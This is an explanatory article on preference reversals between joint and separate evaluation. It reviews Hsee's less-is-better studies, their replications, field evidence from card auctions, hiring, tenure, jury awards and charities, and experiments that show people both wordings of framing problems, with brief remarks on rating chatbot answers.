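Without the range, the 20-disc machine was $44 ahead when students saw one machine and $24 behind when they saw both. With the range, the reversal disappeared, and the 20-disc machine was $45 behind when students saw one machine and $36 behind when they saw both.

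Hsee assigned students to the versions at random and used the same machines throughout. The two halves of the table differ only in a sentence about the range, so that sentence must have removed the reversal. Everyone answered in dollars, so a different response scale cannot explain the result. Hsee also argues against the prominence principle, which holds that people give extra weight to the most important attribute when they choose. If sound quality mattered more in joint evaluation simply because it was more important, the reversal should have appeared with or without the range.

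Hsee also checked whether knowing the range made distortion easier to judge. Students who saw one machine rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how good an idea they had of what its distortion figure meant. The average rose from 1.98 to 2.53 when they knew the range, while the equivalent rating for disc capacity stayed at about 3.2. Students still found distortion harder to judge than capacity, so a reversal can disappear even when one attribute remains harder to evaluate than the other.

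Among students who saw one machine, the range raised the price of the better-sounding one by only $10 but cut the price of the other by $79. The simplest version of the hypothesis does not predict this difference. If students without the range had regarded both distortion figures as neutral, it should have raised one price about as much as it lowered the other. Perhaps 0.01% sounds like almost no distortion, so students assumed it was good until they learned that it was close to the worst on the market. In that case the range corrected a false belief. The experiment therefore supports Sher and McKenzie's account, in which the second option provides information about the market, about as well as it supports Hsee's.

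### Less is better

In the experiments described so far, each option was better in one respect. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) studied pairs in which one option was plainly worth more.

Hsee asked 83 students to imagine a goodbye present from a friend. Some imagined a $45 wool scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, and others a $55 wool coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. On a scale from 0 to 6, students rated the giver of the scarf as more generous (5.63) than the giver of the coat (5.00). Hsee argues that generosity should depend on what a gift costs, so the scarf should not be rated higher. But a recipient could reasonably think that a friend who buys nearly the best scarf in the shop is making more effort than one who buys nearly the cheapest coat. The study also had no joint condition, so it doesn't show whether students who saw both gifts would have rated the giver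 of the coat as more generous.

The three other experiments had both conditions and asked for prices. In one, 69 students imagined buying ice cream on a beach in Chicago. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which looked underfilled, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, which overflowed. In a second version with 98 students, life-size drawings replaced the measurements, and the larger serving exactly filled its cup. The last experiment, with 104 students, used the clearance sale of dinnerware.

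| | More, alone | Less, alone | More, together | Less, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, underfilled or overfilled | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, level or overfilled | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware, 31 or 24 intact pieces | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

All six gaps are statistically significant (p < .05), so these are complete reversals, unlike those for the dictionaries and the programmers. Hsee argues that few people know whether 7 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but everyone can see that a cup is overflowing. He predicts that people in the ice cream business, who can judge the amount directly, would be less likely to show the effect.

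The dinnerware result may also reflect how people combine good and less good items. Across four studies, Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found that people tend to average the parts of a bundle when they judge it alone and add them up when they compare it with another. One of their examples is a CV that lists a job at Goldman Sachs, either alone or with a job at the Railway Credit Union. Suppose an employer scores the first job 9 and the second 5. Listing both lowers the average from 9 to 7 but raises the total from 9 to 14, so the extra job hurts the applicant in separate evaluation and helps in joint evaluation. Similarly, broken saucers lower the average quality of a dinnerware set, while the intact cups raise the total. This account describes the reversal well but does not explain why people switch from averaging to adding.

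Another possible cause is omission neglect, the failure to notice that something is missing from an option or its description. The consumer psychologists David Sanbonmatsu and Frank Kardes and their colleagues have studied it since the 1990s by giving people incomplete descriptions of products. People often judge a product confidently from the features listed, and notice the gaps more readily when they can compare it with a product that has a fuller description. Hsee's smaller dinnerware set had dinner plates, bowls and dessert plates but no cups or saucers, and a shopper who saw only that set might not have thought about them. The larger set had eight of each, though two cups and seven saucers were broken.

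The prices suggest that omission neglect played a small part at most. If shoppers had overvalued the smaller set because they overlooked the missing cups, its price should have dropped sharply when they saw a set with cups. It fell by only $2.99. Most of the change came from the larger set, which had the broken pieces and whose price rose by $8.78.

Omission neglect could matter more for chatbot answers. An answer that leaves out an important warning may still read well, but a rater who sees it next to one that includes the warning has a reason to notice the omission.

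### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 published findings in psychology with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. They tested each finding in about half of the 125 samples. By the usual statistical standard, 15 of the 28 held up, including the scarf and coat finding. One that did not came from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), who had found that 70% of people preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50 when the chance of getting either was 1%, but only 35% did when either was certain. In *Many Labs 2* the figures were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction.

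The successful replication of the scarf and coat experiment is good evidence for less-is-better judgments in separate evaluation. It did not test whether comparing the options side by side reverses those judgments, because the original experiment had no joint condition.

*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch and colleagues, 2023) tests the reversal more directly, in a replication with 403 participants. A SIPS conference talk on the same replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), gives the effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

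The programmer study has had a large replication too. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated seven experiments related to whether people treat decisions one by one or as a set, and six of the seven broadly held up. Theirs was a registered report, which means that the journal accepted the plan before they collected any data. This makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives the desired result. The table shows the differences in separate evaluation from both replications:

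| Options seen alone | Original effect size | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Ice cream, underfilled or overfilled | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Programmers | 1.28 | 0.47 |

All four differences went in the original direction, though three were smaller. The joint-evaluation results were weaker. SIPS reports less support for the seemingly obvious finding that people who see both options value the larger amount more, and Wong and Feldman found no reliable difference between the programmers in joint evaluation.

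Their experiment had 896 American participants, about 300 in each condition. To allow for inflation, participants chose a salary in steps of $10,000, from "$50,000 or less" to "$150,000 or more". Treating the end categories as exact amounts, the average offers were roughly:

| | 70 projects, grades of 3.0 | 10 projects, grades of 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $79,000 | $89,000 |
| Seen together | $88,000 | $89,000 |

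As in the original study, comparison helped the candidate with more experience and hardly affected the other. In the replication, however, it closed the gap between them rather than reversing it. The effect sizes were 0.47 in separate evaluation and 0.05 in joint evaluation, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

Wong and Feldman analysed the two salaries from joint evaluation as if different people had set them, which makes a real difference harder to detect. But the salary for the candidate with better grades was still about $1,000 higher, so a more sensitive test would not have shown a reversal.

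They suggest two reasons for the difference from 1996. Some participants may have misread the grade scale, which kept the original five points although American universities now generally use four. They think it more likely that people now value the two qualifications differently. Either explanation would fit the evaluability hypothesis, which does not predict a reversal for every pair. The original joint difference was also uncertain, so the earlier lead may have been partly due to chance.

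Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found the opposite kind of partial result. They ran three studies with a total of 500 participants, but only the last compared joint and separate evaluation. In that study, participants rated how ethical it was to fund programmes for treating a fictitious cancer. In each of nine pairs, one programme saved more patients and the other spared patients a painful symptom. Some participants saw the programmes in pairs and others saw them one at a time.

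Participants who saw the programmes in pairs rated the more effective ones as more ethical (effect size 0.49), while those who saw one at a time rated more and less effective programmes almost identically (0.02). Comparison therefore created a preference in this study, whereas it removed one in the programmer replication.

The participants who saw one programme at a time rated all 18, so they could remember earlier survival rates. Lemli and Landy point out that this probably made the effect of mode smaller than it would have been in pure separate evaluation. On the other hand, they had chosen their materials to favour a reversal and still did not find a full one. In pretests, they looked for symptoms that made people prefer the gentler programme when they saw one at a time, and for survival rates that made people prefer the more effective one when they saw both.

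The final sample was also small, because only 126 of 249 people passed a comprehension check. Lemli and Landy found much the same results when they included everyone.

In these replications, comparing options side by side changes how much people value them relative to each other more reliably than it reverses their ranking. Researchers can choose options close enough in value for the ranking to reverse, but a pair that produced a reversal among students in 1996 may not produce one among online participants nearly thirty years later.

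### Mode or scale in the gambling experiments

The oldest preference reversals involve bets. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, used pairs like this one:

- a 29-in-30 chance of winning €8, worth €7.73 on average
- a 10-in-30 chance of winning €24, worth €8 on average

Many people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. The response scale may explain this, because naming a price in money draws people's attention to the size of the prize. But people normally see both bets when they choose and only one when they name a price, so the switch from joint to separate evaluation could also be responsible.

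Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, separated the effects of evaluation mode and response task in two experiments. When people evaluated the gambles separately, they preferred the riskier ones, whether they were choosing or naming a minimum selling price. When they evaluated the gambles in pairs, they preferred the safer ones in both tasks. The classic reversal disappeared once the evaluation mode was the same for both tasks, which suggests that mode was the cause.

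López-Pérez and Spiegelman tested a related idea, that people reverse their preferences because they have forgotten the other bet by the time they name a price. For each of three pairs of bets, 325 participants in Madrid and Montpellier chose between the two bets and priced each one. The baseline group did all three tasks for a pair in a row. A second group spent 40 seconds adding numbers between the first task and the second. A third group kept a written record of every bet and answer, and a small fourth group did all nine tasks in random order.

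| Condition | Share of pairs with a classic reversal |
|---|---|
| Tasks in a row | 13.9% |
| Interruption | 16.1% |
| Written record | 19.4% |
| Random order | 22.9% |

Reversals were significantly more common with the written record than in the baseline, although the record should have reduced them if forgetting were the cause. They also increased with an interruption and with a random order, but those increases could have been due to chance. López-Pérez and Spiegelman conclude that forgetting the other bet is not an important cause of the reversals.

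This does not directly contradict Schmeltzer and colleagues. Participants with a written record had a reminder of the other bet, but they still priced one bet at a time, and some priced the first bet before seeing the other.

The payment rule also makes the prices hard to interpret. If the computer selected a pricing task for payment, participants played whichever bet they had priced higher, so only the order of the two prices mattered. The average price for the €8 bet above was €13.78, so at least some participants cannot have stated what it was worth to them. The rule also gave everyone a reason to compare the bets, even in the baseline condition.

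The baseline reversal rate was only 13.9%, which also left little room for improvement. The samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points, more than the greatest possible reduction. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the written record, although the significant increase makes a large benefit unlikely.

López-Pérez and Spiegelman also describe experiments that are closer to side-by-side pricing, with conflicting results. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2022) showed people an alternative lottery while they priced a bet, and tracked their eye movements. People who paid attention to the alternative priced the riskier bets lower, as an explanation based on evaluation mode predicts, but the effect was too small to change the reversal rate measurably. Guo found that when people did not know the alternative, classic reversals were much more common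 than reversals in the opposite direction.

The response scale can also matter when the evaluation mode stays the same. In Lemli and Landy's first study, everyone saw the cancer programmes in pairs. Participants favoured the more effective programme 57% of the time when choosing between the two and 62% when rating both, a difference that could easily be chance. Others did a matching task, filling in a missing survival rate so that the two programmes would be equally ethical to fund. Their answers implied a preference for the more effective programme 85% of the time. In another study, students did the matching task and either choosing or rating, about two weeks apart. Their answers favoured the more effective programme 59% of the time in matching and 44% in the other tasks.

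Evaluation mode therefore cannot explain every preference reversal, and response scale cannot explain why salaries changed in Hsee's hiring study. Both probably contribute to the gambling reversals, but these experiments do not show how much each contributes. An AI developer faces the same problem when pairwise choices and pointwise scores rank two models differently, because the two methods differ in both mode and scale.

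### Questionnaires, students and listed attributes

Participants in Hsee's experiments made only hypothetical decisions about dictionaries, programmers and ice cream. People who will not have to pay may name a price with little thought, and a torn cover might matter less to someone who actually needs a dictionary. Auctions of trading cards avoid this problem because bidders spend their own money.

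Hsee's participants were nearly all American university students. The newer samples are broader in age and occupation. *Many Labs 2* covered dozens of countries, but its less-is-better test used the scarf and coat and had no joint condition. There is much less evidence for complete reversals outside the United States.

Most of the experiments also used a single pair of options. The prices that 104 students gave for two dinnerware sets are good evidence about those sets, but they do not show how often reversals occur among sets in shops. Researchers usually choose values that they expect to produce a reversal, which is sensible for testing whether one can happen but tends to exaggerate how common reversals are. Repeating the experiment with the same pair does not solve this, even with a much larger sample.

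The questionnaires also make comparison unusually easy, because they typically name the two attributes that matter and state how each option scores on them. A student comparing programmers reads that one has written 70 programs and the other 10, and only has to decide how much that matters. A person comparing two long chatbot answers gets no such list. They can easily see which answer is longer, but may never discover that one contains a false claim. The laboratory results therefore tell us more about how comparison changes the weight people give to differences they have noticed than about which differences they will notice.

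## Sales, hiring, jury awards and charitable giving

### Baseball cards for real money

List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, ran a test similar to the dinnerware study, but with real sales, at a market where collectors and dealers trade sports cards. One bundle held ten good baseball cards from 1982. The other held the same ten plus three in poor condition that still had some value. An independent grader had assessed the cards, so bidders didn't have to judge their condition themselves. Some people bid on one bundle and others bid on both.

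Alevy, List and Adamowicz (2010), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?*, repeated the auction at a show in Orlando, Florida. They used the same cards but took them out of their graded cases. The ten cards had a book value of about $15 and the thirteen about $18.

The auction rules gave people a reason to bid honestly. Everyone submitted a bid, and the organiser drew a rank at random, say the 20th. The 19 people who had bid more then each bought a bundle at the price of the 20th bid. A bid affected whether someone won but not what they paid, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the cards were worth to them. If someone won both bundles, a coin toss decided which one they bought. These were the average bids in the two studies, each from about 30 to 35 people:

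| | 10 cards, alone | 13 cards, alone | 10 cards, together | 13 cards, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collectors, graded cards | $4.86 | $3.06 | $3.72 | $4.52 |
| Collectors, ungraded cards | $4.05 | $1.82 | $2.89 | $3.32 |
| Dealers, graded cards | $3.20 | $2.70 | $3.09 | $3.45 |
| Dealers, ungraded cards | $3.52 | $3.36 | $3.21 | $3.48 |

Ordinary collectors showed a complete reversal in both studies. With ungraded cards, both gaps that make up the reversal were statistically significant (p < .01). Other people at the shows paid $3 for whichever bundle they preferred. Of these, 42 of 45 collectors and all 28 dealers chose the thirteen cards.

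The dealers' bids moved in the same directions but by much less, and the gaps between bundles seen alone could easily be due to chance. Evaluability predicts this, because dealers know what such cards sell for. But dealers also differ from collectors in that they buy to resell, so a bundle is worth to them what a customer will pay for it, however unappealing the worn cards look.

The reversal also appeared when the cards were graded. Without grades, a collector might reasonably take three worn cards as a sign that the other ten are worse than they seem, but the grades should have removed that worry. Alevy and colleagues add that collectors had the same information about the thirteen graded cards in joint and separate evaluation, but bid $1.46 more for them when they also saw the smaller bundle.

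They also conclude that removing the grades made the reversal larger, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the raw averages, collectors who saw one bundle bid $2.23 less for the thirteen cards when the cards were ungraded and $1.80 less when they were graded. That 43-cent difference is less than half its standard error. In a regression that allows for the possibility that bids of zero hide even lower valuations, the difference is $1.71 (p = .027). The graded and ungraded bids also came from separate experiments, so the bidders may have differed in other ways.

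### Hiring for pay

An auction shows what people will pay, but nothing that happens afterwards can show that a bid was wrong. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) designed a hiring experiment in which later events could show that a choice was wrong. *Management Science* published a version of the paper in 2016.

Some students, acting as employees, did two rounds of a task, either adding up sets of two-digit numbers or searching for words in a grid of letters. Other students then acted as employers and earned $1 for every correct answer their chosen employee had given in the second round. The employers knew an employee's gender and first-round score, and that the average first-round score was 10. In separate evaluation, an employer saw one person and could hire that person or take someone at random from the pool. In joint evaluation, an employer saw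 a man and a woman, one of whom had scored 10 and the other 9, and could hire either or take someone at random.

The researchers chose these tasks because many people expect men to be better at maths and women to be better with words. Among these employees, gender did not predict second-round scores but first-round scores did. In the maths task, employers hired as follows:

| | Woman who scored 10 | Man who scored 9 |
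|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | 44% | 65% |
| Seen together | 57% | 3% |

The other 40% of employers who saw both candidates took someone at random. Over both tasks, about 51% of employers who saw a below-average scorer in separate evaluation hired that person, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation.

Those percentages measure accuracy because the second-round scores already existed and the employers' pay depended on them. An employee who had scored 10 was worth about as much as a random draw, so turning that person down cost nothing on average. Hiring the one who had scored 9 cost less than a dollar, because each extra point in the first round predicted about 0.85 more correct answers in the second round of the maths task and 0.71 in the word task.

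Some of the 51% may have been cautious rather than mistaken. Hiring a person with a known score of 9 is less risky than taking the random draw, and employers more willing to take risks were more likely to choose the draw. In joint evaluation, a cautious employer could hire the person who had scored 10.

Joint evaluation clearly made employers rely more on past scores, but the evidence that it made them rely less on gender is weaker. In separate evaluation, employees of the gender that the stereotype favoured were about 17 percentage points more likely to get the job, and in joint evaluation the gap was about 1 point. The change in the gap was only marginally significant, and it was no longer significant once the analysis also allowed the influence of scores to differ between the two types of evaluation.

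Bohnet and colleagues also tested whether employers disliked hiring women for maths or men for word puzzles. They showed another 110 employers one employee each, along with the employee's second-round score, so they did not have to predict performance. These employers hired men and women at similar rates. The bias in the main experiment therefore seems to have come from mistaken beliefs about who would do well, which a relevant score can override.

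Gender bias may persist in side-by-side comparisons when neither candidate is clearly better qualified. In *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination* (Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues, 2024), 240 people acting as employers chose between pairs of candidates for a logic task and earned money for picking the one who had done better. Some candidates held a certificate for scoring in the top 30% on a test of general knowledge or on a word search. When a man and a woman had identical qualifications, employers chose the man 57% of the time, although the women had not done worse at the logic task. When each had a different certificate, they chose the man 58% of the time. When only one had a certificate, they chose that person 75–85% of the time, with no significant gender bias.

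Side-by-side judgment therefore does not remove a stereotype by itself. Barron and colleagues did not test separate evaluation, so the bias they found might have been larger if employers had seen one candidate at a time. But in every pair that Bohnet and colleagues showed, one candidate had a higher score, so an employer who wanted the better performer had an obvious choice.

Some employers in the logic experiment also behaved as Li and Hsee's idea of justifiability suggests. They favoured women when the candidates had identical qualifications, where a preference for men would have been obvious, but favoured men when the candidates had different certificates and the difference could serve as an excuse. Barron and colleagues estimate that 4–8% of all employers discriminated against women in this hidden way.

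### Promotion at six universities

Masters-Waage, Madera and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure*, looked for a similar effect in 1,804 real promotion and tenure decisions at six American universities. They counted a candidate as jointly evaluated if a colleague in the same department sought promotion to the same rank in the same year, which was true in 906 cases.

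In the simplest analysis, when candidates came up alone, the share of negative votes from their departments was about 10 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic candidates than for white and Asian candidates. When candidates came up alongside others, the gap was close to zero. With controls for research record, department size and other factors, joint evaluation was associated with a share of negative votes 9 points lower for Black and Hispanic candidates and 3 points higher for white and Asian candidates. Only 17% of the professors the researchers surveyed thought joint evaluation would help Black and Hispanic candidates, while 43% thought separate evaluation would.

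The researchers did not assign candidates to be judged alone or together, but they argue that timing made the split close to random. Universities largely determine when a candidate comes up for review, and the two groups had similar research records and years in rank. Candidates in joint evaluation came from larger departments, but the result held when the researchers controlled for department size. Departments with two candidates in one year could still differ from others in unmeasured ways.

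Joint evaluation had no significant effect on the racial gap in unanimous votes, and no significant direct effect on the gap in the provost's vote, which decides the promotion. Masters-Waage and colleagues report a 16.2% increase in the likelihood that a Black or Hispanic candidate is promoted, but they calculated it by tracing the effect of department votes on the provost's vote. They found no effect of evaluation mode on gender differences, though there was no gender gap in department votes to begin with.

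Departments had about a month to decide and could discuss candidates one after another, so the study compares something like sequential evaluation with a more isolated judgment. It suggests that the effect does not require considering two candidates at the same time. It cannot show that joint evaluation led departments to choose better scholars, because nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done.

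### Jury awards and comparison within a category

Promotion committees compare academics with other academics, but courts set damages for different kinds of harm, such as burns and fraud, in separate trials, usually with different jurors. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) asked people to act as jurors and set punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation.

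Kahneman describes a pair of cases in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In one, a child suffered burns because a company's pyjamas were not fire-resistant enough. In the other, a bank lost $10 million through another bank's dishonest dealings. People awarded more to the bank when they judged one case alone, but more to the child when they judged the two together. Across several such pairs, awards for personal injury were more than twice as large in joint evaluation as in separate evaluation.

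The proposed explanation is that people compare a case seen alone with others in its category, as with cyanide fishing and blood cancer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a common scale of seriousness the child's burns are at 70 and the fraud is at 50, while a typical injury case is at 75 and a typical financial case is at 35. The burns are then 5 points below the typical injury case and the fraud is 15 points above the typical financial case, so the fraud seems worse. When people see both cases, they can compare them directly, and the burns are 20 points more serious.

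The bank's $10 million loss complicates this explanation because it gave jurors a starting figure that the child's burn did not. Kahneman reports that in joint evaluation the bank's award stayed tied to its loss while the child's award rose. If jurors had only switched from comparing within a category to comparing across categories, one might expect the bank's award to have fallen as the child's rose. The size of the loss probably contributed to the reversal.

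Lawmakers can produce the same inconsistency. In Kahneman's example, American regulations capped the fine for a serious breach of worker-safety rules at $7,000, while the fine for a breach of the Wild Bird Conservation Act could reach $25,000. Each limit may look sensible beside other penalties in the same field, so the inconsistency appears only when someone compares the two fields. Jurors normally can't make such comparisons because they don't learn what other juries have awarded.

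### Public goods

Surveys about public spending show the same pattern. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) described problems in short headlines, including one about skin cancer among farm workers and one about Australian mammals that hunters had nearly wiped out. When each person considered only one problem, those asked about the mammals offered more than those asked about the workers. People who considered both problems offered more to help the workers.

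*Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) compared cleaner air with improvements in consumer goods. The consumer goods did better when people stated how much they would pay for each improvement, and cleaner air did better when people chose between the two. The difference could come from the response scale as well as from comparison. However, in one of the choice questions, people picked the improvement they would pay more for, so a switch from thinking about money to thinking about importance is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

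The difference matters to governments, which use surveys to estimate the value of things that nobody sells. In contingent valuation, respondents typically say what they would pay for a single programme, while in a choice experiment they choose among several. Alevy and colleagues note that the two methods can give quite different values, and that neither always gives the higher one. In one comparison, contingent valuation gave much higher figures, which the researchers attributed to people forgetting about substitutes when they considered a programme on its own.

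Alevy and colleagues also asked people in Maryland about wetlands and farmland, in questions modelled on the card auctions. One programme would fully clean up or permanently protect 500 acres. The other would do the same and also partly clean up or temporarily protect 50 more. People were asked whether they would give a fixed sum, either $50 or $100, but did not have to pay it. When people saw only one programme, 62% of those shown the smaller one said they would give, compared with 58% of those shown the larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people saw both, 49% chose the larger, 26% chose the smaller and 25% would not give to either.

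Comparison created a preference for the larger programme but did not reverse an existing one. Although the two programmes cost the same, about a third of those willing to give chose the smaller one, a much higher share than the 3 of 45 card collectors who took the smaller bundle. Perhaps some people regarded a partial clean-up as a waste of money. The smaller programme was also always listed first, which may have led more people to choose it.

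Seeing both programmes also raised the share of people willing to give at all from 60% to 75%. A survey that offers several programmes may therefore change the apparent support for action as well as how people rank the programmes.

### Charities

Donors usually see one appeal at a time. Caviola and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, described charities by their overhead, the share of money spent on administration, and by how many lives they saved for a given sum. People who saw a single charity were willing to give more if its overhead was low, regardless of how many lives it saved. People who saw two charities together based their donations on lives saved.

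Overhead is easy to evaluate because it is a percentage and most people assume that a low one is good, but few people know how many lives a charity should save for $1,000. Caviola and colleagues also found that people valued low overhead for its own sake, so some of its appeal remains even when effectiveness is easy to judge. Valuing it this way is a mistake for a donor who wants to save lives, because the number of lives saved per dollar already reflects administrative costs.

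In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) studied appeals for sick children. When people considered one appeal, they gave more to a single child identified by name and photograph than to a group of children identified the same way. When they had to choose between the child and the group, they preferred the group. The appeals asked for the same total sum, so the money would help more children if it went to the group.

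This research involved real donations, so its findings don't rest only on how generous people say they are in questionnaires. But participants in the joint condition made a choice, while those in the separate condition gave an amount, so evaluation mode may not be the only cause. Evaluability also seems an incomplete explanation, since most people know without a comparison that eight sick children are more than one. Kogut and Ritov's work suggests that emotion is involved, because a single identified child caused more distress than a group did. A donor who sees both appeals may feel just as much for the single child but find it hard to justify leaving the others without help.

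### Where there is a right answer

Of these studies, only the hiring experiment checked decisions against a later result. The card auctions can instead be checked against the rule used for the dinnerware, that the larger bundle cannot be worth less than the smaller one. This rule shows that the collectors' ranking in separate evaluation was wrong, but not which price was wrong. Collectors who saw one graded bundle bid $1.14 more for the ten cards and $1.46 less for the thirteen than collectors did in joint evaluation.

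In the charity studies, a donation can be judged a mistake only if the donor's aim is to help as many people as possible. Someone who gives because a particular child's story moved them has not made a mistake in this sense, though many people would object on moral grounds to deciding who gets treatment that way.

No later measurement can show which jury award, tenure vote or level of spending on wetlands was correct, so choosing between joint and separate evaluation requires a further argument. Alevy and colleagues offer one for each. Joint evaluation leads people to prefer more of a good thing to less, as they should. Separate evaluation is closer to how people mostly experience a policy once it is in place, because they see its effects in isolation. Some AI outputs can be tested, such as a program that can be run to see whether it works, but no test can settle which of two condolence letters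 is kinder.

Joint evaluation did better wherever there was a standard for judging the answers, but the choice of materials favoured it. In the card and charity studies, people evaluating options separately neglected the attribute that mattered by that standard, such as the number of cards or of lives saved. The hiring experiment was a harder test, because showing a man and a woman together also makes their gender more conspicuous. Employers still mostly avoided the weaker performer, but they could see each candidate's score.

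## Experiments that show people both wordings

In the sales, hiring and charity studies, people who judged side by side saw two different options. Framing experiments describe the same facts in two ways. The best-known is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Officials expect an outbreak to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes for fighting it. In one version, Programme A will save 200 people, while Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same outcomes in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people will die, and under B there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

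LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave each Princeton student one version of the problem. Of those who read about lives saved, 28% chose the gamble, compared with 68% of those who read about deaths. A student who saw both versions might notice that saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400, and give the same answer to both. Researchers have tested this by asking the same person both versions at different times, putting both descriptions into a single question, and having rival speakers each present one.

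### Answering both versions

LeBoeuf and Shafir gave another 292 students both versions about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between and different names for the programmes. Of these students, 72% chose the same programme both times. Three-quarters of the others switched in the usual direction, taking the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that Frisch (1993) and Stanovich and West (1998) found similar shares.

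The same students also voted twice in an imaginary election. The candidates' policies stayed the same, but a different candidate represented the status quo each time. Here 62% voted consistently, and only 43% of students were consistent on both problems. LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that the election problem changes more than the wording, so some students may have had a reason to switch.

An earlier experiment found much more inconsistency. In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) gave 31 students nine pairs of problems, never showing both versions of a problem in a row. On the disease problem, 65% answered the two versions differently. But the students rated their preference from 1 to 10, so a move from 4 to 5 presumably counted as a different answer. Many people would move that far if they rated an identical problem twice, and a choice between two programmes would not show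 such small shifts. The share of people who count as inconsistent therefore depends on the response scale. The shifts were not all noise, though, since the average rating moved towards the gamble, from 4.4 to 6.4.

Frisch then showed the students both versions together and asked whether people should treat them the same or differently. Only 10% said people should treat them differently. At least 55% of the students had therefore given different answers without believing the difference in wording justified it.

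They felt otherwise about some of the other problems. In one, a person develops a painful tennis elbow and estimates how often they will play over the next six months. The person has paid $300 to join a tennis club in one version but not in the other. Economists generally hold that money already spent should make no difference, but 77% of students gave different estimates and 73% said the two situations deserved different answers. Frisch calls this a pseudo framing effect. Showing people both versions cannot be expected to remove it, because they see the difference and think it justifies different answers.

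Some critics make a similar point about the disease problem itself. Stanovich and West (2000) explain in *Individual differences in reasoning* that Berkeley and Humphreys argued that "200 people will be saved" can suggest that further efforts might save more, while "400 people will die" does not. Someone who reads the sentences that way can give different answers to the two versions without contradiction. Few students in Frisch's study defended different answers after comparing the versions, which counts against this as a full explanation, although the sample was small.

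### Who gives the same answer twice

LeBoeuf and Shafir also measured need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much people enjoy effortful thinking. On the disease problem, 79% of students with scores in the upper half were consistent, compared with 65% in the lower half. The shares who were consistent on both problems were 52% and 33%.

But LeBoeuf and Shafir found the usual framing effect in students' first answers, and it was about as large among students who enjoyed thinking as among those who enjoyed it less. In their earlier experiment, 365 students each saw one version of up to seven problems, and half of the students had to explain their choices. All seven problems produced framing effects, and neither explaining a choice nor enjoying thinking reliably reduced them.

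Intelligence shows much the same pattern. Stanovich and West report that when each person answered both versions of the disease problem in their 1998 experiment, most were consistent, and those people had higher cognitive ability. Their 2008 paper, *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found no correlation between cognitive ability and many biases, including framing effects. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, the correlation is absent when different people see each version. A preregistered replication, *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, reports that whenever studies in the wider literature found more capable people less prone to the effect, those people had seen both versions, though some studies found no link even then.

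Stanovich and West used their 1998 result to argue that treating the two versions alike is correct, because people who understand the problem better tend to do so. LeBoeuf and Shafir object that the result does not show that able people are unaffected by framing. Both can be right, because a careful student may correctly think that the two versions deserve the same answer and still have based that answer on whichever version came first.

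### Consistent with what?

The totals from the disease problem make it possible to estimate how much the second wording mattered. Among first answers, 25% of students who began with lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who began with deaths, a gap of 32 percentage points. Over both answers, the gap was smaller. Students who chose the same programme twice add nothing to it, so it equals the share who switched in the usual direction (about 21%) minus the share who switched the other way (about 7%), which is 14 points. Half of the students began with each version, so 14 is the average of the gap in first answers and the gap in second answers, $g_2$:

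$$\frac{32 + g_2}{2} \approx 14, \qquad g_2 \approx -4$$

The wording that students had just read therefore made almost no difference overall to their second answers. If they had all forgotten the earlier version, the gap should have been about 32 points again. If they had all repeated their first choice, it would have been about −32, because the students now reading about deaths would have kept the cautious answers they gave when reading about lives saved. A gap near zero could mean that some students repeated their first choice while others reacted afresh, or that neither wording influenced students the second time. The totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

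Lawson, Larrick and colleagues (2021), in *Framing, Fast and Slow*, offer more direct evidence that people repeat their answers. They gave 1,846 people both versions of 12 problems of six types, in two sessions at least a day apart. People who saw both versions of a problem at the same time answered more consistently than people who saw one version per session.

In another study, Lawson and colleagues put both versions of a gamble on one page and varied which came first. When the version about gains came first, more people chose the certain option in both. The order should not have mattered if seeing the two versions together had led people to work out what they really preferred. Lawson and colleagues conclude that people formed an impression from the first version and made their second answer match it.

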